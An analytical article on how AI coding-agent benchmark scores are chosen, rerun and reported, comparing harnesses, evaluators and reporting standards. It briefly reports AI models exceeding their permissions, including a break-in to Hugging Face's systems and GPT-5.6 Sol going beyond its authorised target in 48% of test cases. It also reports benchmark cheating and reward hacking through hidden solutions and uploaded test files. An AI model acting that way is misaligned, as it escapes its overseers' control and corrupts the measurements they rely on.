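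A long list of results makes this harder. Anthropic's June system card covers more than 40 capability benchmarks, including some on which Mythos 5 did no better than its predecessor, Mythos Preview. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, for example, Mythos 5 scored 64.5% and Mythos Preview scored 64.7%. Google DeepMind's table for Gemini 3.7 Flash also includes some benchmarks on which the model scored lower than others. It scored 65.3% on DeepSWE, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 69.6%.

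Developers also select which competitors to include. Google compared Gemini 3.7 Flash with Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 rather than with the strongest models from those companies. That is reasonable for an inexpensive model, but first place in the table means only that it beat others in its class.

OpenAI's announcements emphasise a shorter list of benchmarks. Its page for GPT-6 Astra opens with five: Terminal-Bench-Science, ARC-AGI-3, FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) organises its capability tests around three risks (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself), so readers must go to the announcement for general agentic scores.

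Developers often have good reasons to drop a benchmark. Anthropic left the image-reasoning test MMMU-Pro out of its Mythos Preview card because it could not resolve its concerns about contamination, according to hugobowne's summary *Section 6*. Contamination usually raises a score, so Anthropic probably left out a favorable result.

OpenAI's decisions about SWE-bench look more suspicious. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, so R&D World's June comparison has no GPT-5.5 score to set beside Mythos 5's 95.5%. In July OpenAI also withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro, a month after Anthropic published a table in which GPT-5.5 trailed Mythos 5 by 21.7 points. But the tests really were faulty, whatever OpenAI's motives. OpenAI published its evidence, and Scale AI's repairs to Pro broadly confirmed it. Readers still lose a common measure for comparing new models with old ones.

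A developer may also choose to keep reporting an old benchmark. In August 2026, Google DeepMind still reported Gemini 3.7 Flash's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, although version 3.0 had already replaced it. Google may have finished its tests before the new version was ready, and using an older version makes it easier to compare the model with its predecessors. But a reader who saw only the older test would not learn that the model solves about one in nine tasks on version 4.0.

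### Benchmarks that developers build themselves

Some of the most quoted results come from tests that only their owner can run. CursorBench is the best-known example among coding agents, and Anthropic's June system card gives it its own section. On version 3.2, *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists Fable 5 at 70.5% for $17.32 per task and Opus 5 at 70.0% for $8.23. The price difference is more useful to a customer than the half-point difference in score.

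Cursor has a strong case for a private benchmark. The tasks come from its own engineers' work, so they stay out of public code and resemble what its customers do. When every public test leaks or saturates within a year, a company choosing models for its product needs another way to compare them.

However, outsiders can't audit CursorBench as OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, or tell how comparable scores on version 3.2 are with those on earlier versions. Cursor also competes with the companies it ranks. There is no sign that it has skewed the results in its own favor, and it published a GPT-5.4 score above that of its own Composer 2. But Composer was trained in Cursor's harness, which would help it even if Cursor had written every task and test fairly.

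AI developers also build their own tests of their models. After the incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI created an evaluation of whether a model that faces a very hard or impossible task goes beyond what it has permission to do. No public benchmark covered this behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. A drop that large is very unlikely to be chance, but how far above zero Astra's true rate could be depends on the number of cases. If there were no violations in 100 independent cases, the rate could still be as high as about 3%. If Astra's training included similar situations, it may also be less reliable elsewhere than this result suggests.

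Developers report other results from their own tests without the figures readers need to interpret them. Anthropic had Fable 5 play the card game Slay the Spire and reports that persistent memory improved its performance three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. Anthropic doesn't give the underlying scores, so the gains could be 3 points and 1 point, or 30 and 10.

Launch pages also cite customers' private tests. Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5 cites trading evaluations from the firm IMC and a finance benchmark from the software company Hebbia, on which the model had the highest score. OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra quotes a customer whose internal benchmark the model topped. These customers know their own work better than any benchmark designer, and they have money at stake in choosing well. But the developer decides which customers to quote and is unlikely to include one whose tests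 went badly.

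## Independent reruns and shared reporting rules

An outside evaluator who tests every model in the same setup can remove many of the differences between developers' tables, but few published scores have been checked this way. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

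Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which supplied the CORE-Bench comparison of Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, was an early attempt to fill this gap for agents. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks. Only two of those benchmarks had previously been used to test four or more of the nine models in the same harness.

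### What each evaluator holds fixed

On SWE-bench, outside evaluators mostly pick one simple harness and run every model in it. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, Scale AI's official leaderboard, began with the SWE-Agent harness and uses mini-SWE-agent for its newest entries. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) runs the same 731 public tasks in Terminus-2, which also gives the model little more than a command line.

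Epoch AI uses its own simple loop with a shell and two editing tools, chosen to match those in Anthropic's and OpenAI's interfaces. On February 12, 2026, it replaced its harness, containers and token limits for SWE-bench Verified and retested the main models. Their scores rose significantly although the models had not changed. Epoch AI's SWE-bench Verified graph now leaves out the older results by default, so readers don't mistake the effect of the new method for progress in the models.

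Kapoor and colleagues deliberately varied the harness, using specialised harnesses on most benchmarks and also trying a general one on three. The specialised harness scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, though the general one usually cost less.

Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index compares products. Each row is a combination of product, model and settings, such as GPT-6 Astra in Codex at max effort. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks*, the index is the plain average of three benchmark scores.

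Terminal-Bench lets each submitter choose the harness but keeps almost everything else the same. Its leaderboard uses Harbor, software that starts the containers, runs the agents and records the results. Harbor's *Submit to a leaderboard* requires at least five attempts per task and forbids custom time or resource limits. The table compares these arrangements.

| Evaluator | Harness | Attempts per task | Errors and limits |
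|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues | Mostly specialised; a general one on three benchmarks | 21,730 attempts in total | Repaired harness bugs and searched logs for causes of failure |
| Epoch AI (SWE-bench Verified) | Its own simple loop; some results in Claude Code and Codex | Not given | Leaves out 16 unreliable tasks; an agent over the token limit submits its current work |
| Artificial Analysis | Mainly the developer's own product | 3, averaged | Zero for errors, timeouts and blocked attempts |
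| Scale Labs | SWE-Agent, later mini-SWE-agent | Apparently 1 | 250 turns, or 50 for some entries |
| CAIS | Terminus-2; Codex as a check | Not given | 100 minutes for the agent and 100 for the tests |
| Terminal-Bench | Submitter's choice | At least 5 | The benchmark's own limits; zero for reward hacking |

Evaluators who use the same time limit can still score timeouts differently. One public Harbor record covers five attempts by Claude Opus 4.7 at the Terminal-Bench task `adaptive-rejection-sampler`. It lists an average score of 0.60, or three passes, and three errors, with timeout as the error type. At least one attempt must therefore have both timed out and passed, presumably because the agent had already done the work. Artificial Analysis scores errors and timeouts as zero, so it would give the same five attempts an average of 0.40 or less.

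Reruns can also bias a score. Harbor lets submitters combine several jobs in one entry, for example to rerun failed tasks. This is harmless if they rerun only attempts that crashed for reasons unrelated to the agent. But suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task, and the submitter repeats the task once whenever the first attempt fails, then averages. The expected score is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.5) = 62.5%

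instead of 50%, even though every attempt counts. Harbor makes submitted jobs public and generally doesn't let their owners edit or delete them, so reviewers can look for selective repeats.

Some submitters have broken the rules. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* reports that the company OpenBlock changed the time limits in one submission and later hid encrypted solutions inside its agent's program. QuantFlow, another company, uploaded the test files along with its agent, which it says was an accident. The maintainers removed the entries that contained hidden solutions or test files. They now require a trajectory for every passing attempt, which an agent checks for cheating.

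### Developers' scores beside independent ones

SWE-bench Pro offers the best comparison because two outside evaluators ran some of the same models on its original public set. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

| Model | Developer's score | CAIS, Terminus-2 | CAIS, Codex | Scale Labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7 | 50.5 | 54.7 | 59.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4 | 38.3 | 50.7 | – |
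| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.4 | 37.4 | 52.1 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4 | 56.7 | – | 51.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.6 | 51.4 | – | 45.9 |

The developers' scores are sometimes higher than those from independent reruns and sometimes lower. OpenAI's figures exceed the Terminus-2 results by 7.2 to 16.1 points, but Anthropic's figure for Opus 4.6 is 3.3 points below CAIS's. Compared with Scale Labs' results, the developers' scores range from 1.4 points lower to 5.7 points higher.

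The harness explains most of the gap between OpenAI's scores for its models and CAIS's. Switching from Terminus-2 to Codex recovers 12.4 of the 16.1 points for GPT-5.4 mini, 14.7 of 15.0 for nano, and 4.2 of 7.2 for the full-size GPT-5.4. The remaining 0.3 to 3.7 points could come from chance, hardware or CAIS's repairs to the containers. OpenAI's scores are therefore fairly accurate for its models in Codex, but they greatly overstate how well the two small models work with a bare shell.

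The order of the two leading models in the table depends on the evaluator. Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points in CAIS's runs and trails it by 7.2 points on Scale Labs' leaderboard. By the rule of thumb for paired comparisons, a gap of about 3.6 points is significant on 731 tasks, so chance is a poor explanation for either result.

Scale Labs ran GPT-5.4 in mini-SWE-agent, which is about as minimal as Terminus-2, and got a score 8.6 points higher, so a bare shell can't be the whole explanation either. Unlike Scale Labs, CAIS hid each project's later history and blocked GitHub. GPT-5.4 lost 3.8 points on SWE-bench Multilingual when Cursor closed similar leaks, so looking up answers might account for part of the gap. The rest may come from CAIS's 100-minute limit, which could stop a model that thinks for a long time, or from smaller differences between the two harnesses.

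An independent evaluator's own figures can vary just as much. Scale AI first reported 23.3% for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Pro. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, an earlier leaderboard with a 250-turn limit and no cost cap, lists GPT-5 at high effort with 36.3%, and the current leaderboard lists 41.8%. The first result was probably lower because of its 50-turn limit, though the effort setting may have changed too.

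GPT-5.1's reported scores also differ on SWE-bench Verified. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified*, a blog post about the February upgrade, gives a score of 68% from Epoch AI and 76.3% from OpenAI. The post attributes the gap to the harness but doesn't make clear whether the 68% came before or after the upgrade. Missing tasks can't explain the whole gap. Epoch AI scored 484 of the 500 tasks, so its result on the full set would be between 65.8% and 69.0%. If OpenAI ran only 477, as it had for GPT-5, its full score would be at least 72.8%, leaving a gap of at least 3.8 points.

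Margins of error also need checking, because sites may report them differently. The Terminal-Bench website lists a version 2.1 entry at 83.8% ± 1.2%, while Harbor's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* leaderboard has an 83.8% entry with ± 2.3%. The margins differ in the same way for entries at 79.3% (± 1.5% and ± 2.9%) and 78.9% (± 1.3% and ± 2.6%). In each case the second margin is close to 1.96 times the first, so the first is apparently one standard error and the second a 95% confidence interval. Comparing them directly would make one test seem twice as precise as the other.

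### What limits outside evaluators

Cost limits which models get tested. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on their whole study. On Online Mind2Web, a web browsing benchmark, they ran Claude Sonnet 4 instead of the more expensive Claude Opus 4.1 because they expected running Opus 4.1 to cost about $20,000. Their leaderboard therefore can't show whether the most expensive model would have been worth its price on that benchmark.

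Reruns also arrive late. When the software vendor Morph checked Scale's public leaderboard on September 14, 2026, it found no entries for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 or Kimi K3, so readers had to rely on the developers for those models' SWE-bench Pro scores. Safeguards that hand tasks to another model, as with Fable 5, can further delay or complicate testing.

Private tasks limit which models an evaluator can test. Scale keeps 276 tasks from 18 startups' codebases private, and Opus 4.1 scored 17.8% on them, compared with 22.7% on the public set. The evaluator has to send the private code to whichever company hosts the model. If that company stores requests or offers weak guarantees about their use, the evaluator must leave the model out or risk exposing the tasks. A model may therefore be missing from a private leaderboard for reasons unrelated to its ability.

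Developers help pay for some of these evaluations. Grants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai and SpaceX AI support the Terminal-Bench leaderboard runs. Gian Segato, who devised the method in Anthropic's article on infrastructure, ran the experiments that set version 4.0's resource limits. Kapoor and colleagues received API credits from OpenAI. There is no sign that the money has changed any score, and having several competing sponsors is safer than having one. Public trajectories are a better safeguard because they let outsiders check the results without trusting the sponsors or the maintainers.

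Artificial Analysis can keep its Coding Agent Index current only by changing what it measures. The index went through eight versions between May and November 2026. Artificial Analysis replaced its subset of SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in June, then replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode in October. It also moved from Terminal-Bench 2.0 to 2.1, then to 4.0 and 4.1. The third component, a set of questions about code, kept its name for a while, but Artificial Analysis changed its scoring twice and its judge at least once.

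Each component supplies a third of the index, so replacing one with a harder version can lower every model's score at once. Fable 5 scored about 40 points lower on Terminal-Bench 4.0 than on 2.1. A drop of that size in one component would lower the index by about 13 points with no change in the model. Artificial Analysis therefore advises readers to compare scores only within the current set of components. The 67 it gave GPT-6 Astra on September 3 is not comparable with a score from November.

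The November change to Terminal-Bench 4.1 altered only the verifiers, so Artificial Analysis regraded its saved outputs instead of rerunning the agents. It kept the old scores for attempts that the new verifiers couldn't grade and for attempts whose result changed only because a verifier was inconsistent, so a score labelled 4.1 can include a few verdicts from 4.0.

Finally, rerunning a benchmark doesn't fix its broken tasks. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken, which would affect CAIS's and Scale Labs' runs as well as its own.

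### Checklists and official guidance

Researchers have proposed many standard forms for reporting evaluations. Reuel and colleagues observe that evaluators have rarely adopted them, because filling them in repeats work already done for a model or system card. Their own system, Evaluation Cards, gathers what evaluators have already published and marks what is missing. It also records which part of a benchmark and which metric a score refers to, so that pass@1 on one subset isn't listed beside pass@5 on another as if they were comparable.

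Of the results it covers, 96.5% lack at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them, such as the temperature, the token limit or the prompt. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders had supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. But these settings mostly describe how the model generates text, so Cursor's open and sealed runs of Opus 4.8 could match on all of them even though their scores differ by 14 points.

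The reporting section of NIST AI 800-2, a US draft of voluntary practices, covers statistical uncertainty, results for individual tasks, the release of transcripts and the need to limit claims to what the evidence supports, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The Princeton researchers want the draft to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement. In their own work, they ran each task five times because two agents that both score 70% can differ in whether they fail the same tasks every time.

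The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES, brings together government bodies from ten members, including the US, the UK and the EU. Its July 2026 guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, still builds on NIST's draft. The network asks evaluators to keep full logs and to record the model version, the host, the exact version of the evaluation code, the settings, and whether safeguards were on. These records would answer many of the questions in earlier sections, although the guidance does not cover agentic evaluations.

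One of its recommendations works poorly for agentic benchmarks. The guidance suggests adjusting a setup on 70–80% of a benchmark's tasks and computing the final score on the rest, so that the setup isn't tuned to the tasks used for the reported score. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, that would leave 13 to 20 of the 66 tasks for the final score. A score of 50% on 20 tasks has a standard error of 11 percentage points, which is too large to separate most leading models. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and an evaluator could avoid the problem by tuning on a different benchmark.

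The guidance also recommends checking early results against the developer's published scores and investigating large discrepancies. This catches broken setups. CAIS did something similar when it reproduced OpenAI's results in Codex. But an evaluator who keeps looking for bugs when a score is too low, and stops when it matches, will tend to confirm whatever the developer reported. Publishing the earlier results and each change to the setup would let readers judge how much this happened.

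Other NIST work covers parts of the problem. In NIST AI 800-3, CAISI shows how statistical models can often measure uncertainty more precisely. It tested 22 AI models on three benchmarks, none of them agentic. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August draft that helps organisations design tests for their own needs, including tests of agents. Such tests may predict an organisation's results better than a public benchmark, but they won't make two organisations' scores comparable. CAISI also recommends that evaluators agree on what agents may do in each benchmark. An agreed rule about web access would have prevented much of the confusion over SWE-bench Pro.

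The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further for developers that sign it. As the network's guidance notes, an appendix on safety and security requires model evaluations to have internal validity (the result follows from the test), external validity (it carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility (it holds up when someone repeats the work). The appendix concerns assessments of serious risks, so a developer could follow it and still publish a launch table without naming the harness.

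Terminal-Bench's rules are narrower than any of these documents but easier to enforce, because submitters must follow them to appear on the leaderboard. The rules specify the task version, resource limits, number of attempts and release of trajectories, but submitters can choose the harness and reasoning effort. The rules don't apply to scores that developers publish elsewhere.

The public records can also be used to build new benchmarks. Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index* explains that the maintainers took stored trials from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and kept only tasks that these models together solved in at most 6 of 18 attempts. This method saves a great deal of computing, but it selects tasks partly for those three models' failures, so comparing them with an equally good model that wasn't used in the selection would be somewhat unfair to them.

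### The facts needed to compare two scores

Eight facts about each score are enough to tell whether two results come from matching tests. The table lists them for GPT-5.4's conflicting SWE-bench Pro scores, using what the two evaluators publish with their results.

| Fact | CAIS (50.5%) | Scale Labs (59.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, host, date, effort and any fallback model | GPT-5.4 at extra high effort; no host or date | GPT-5.4 at extra high effort; no host or date |
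| Tasks and benchmark version | 731 public tasks, in CAIS's repaired copy | 731 public tasks |
| Harness and its version | Terminus-2; no version | mini-SWE-agent; no version |
| Memory, processors, network access and project history | 16 GB and 8 processors; GitHub blocked and later history hidden | Not given |
| Limits on time, tokens, turns or money | 100 minutes | 250 turns; no cost cap |
| Attempts per task and how they produce the score | Not given | Apparently one attempt |
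| Treatment of errors, timeouts and refusals | Not given | Not given |
| Verifier version and rule for copied answers | The benchmark's tests; no scoring rule for copying | The benchmark's tests; no scoring rule for copying |

The host and date belong on the list because Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies replace a model's weights without changing its name. The prompt and tools don't need separate entries if the harness is public and the evaluator gives its exact version. Prices matter to a buyer, but a reader can compare success rates without them.

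Even when all eight facts match, readers also need the result for each task to rule out chance as the explanation for a small lead. The comparison doesn't require trajectories, but outsiders need them to check that the agents followed the stated rules.

The table leaves four possible causes of the 8.6-point gap for GPT-5.4: the harness, the container, the limits and details that neither evaluator reports. Running mini-SWE-agent in CAIS's sealed containers with CAIS's time limit would show how much of the gap comes from the harness.
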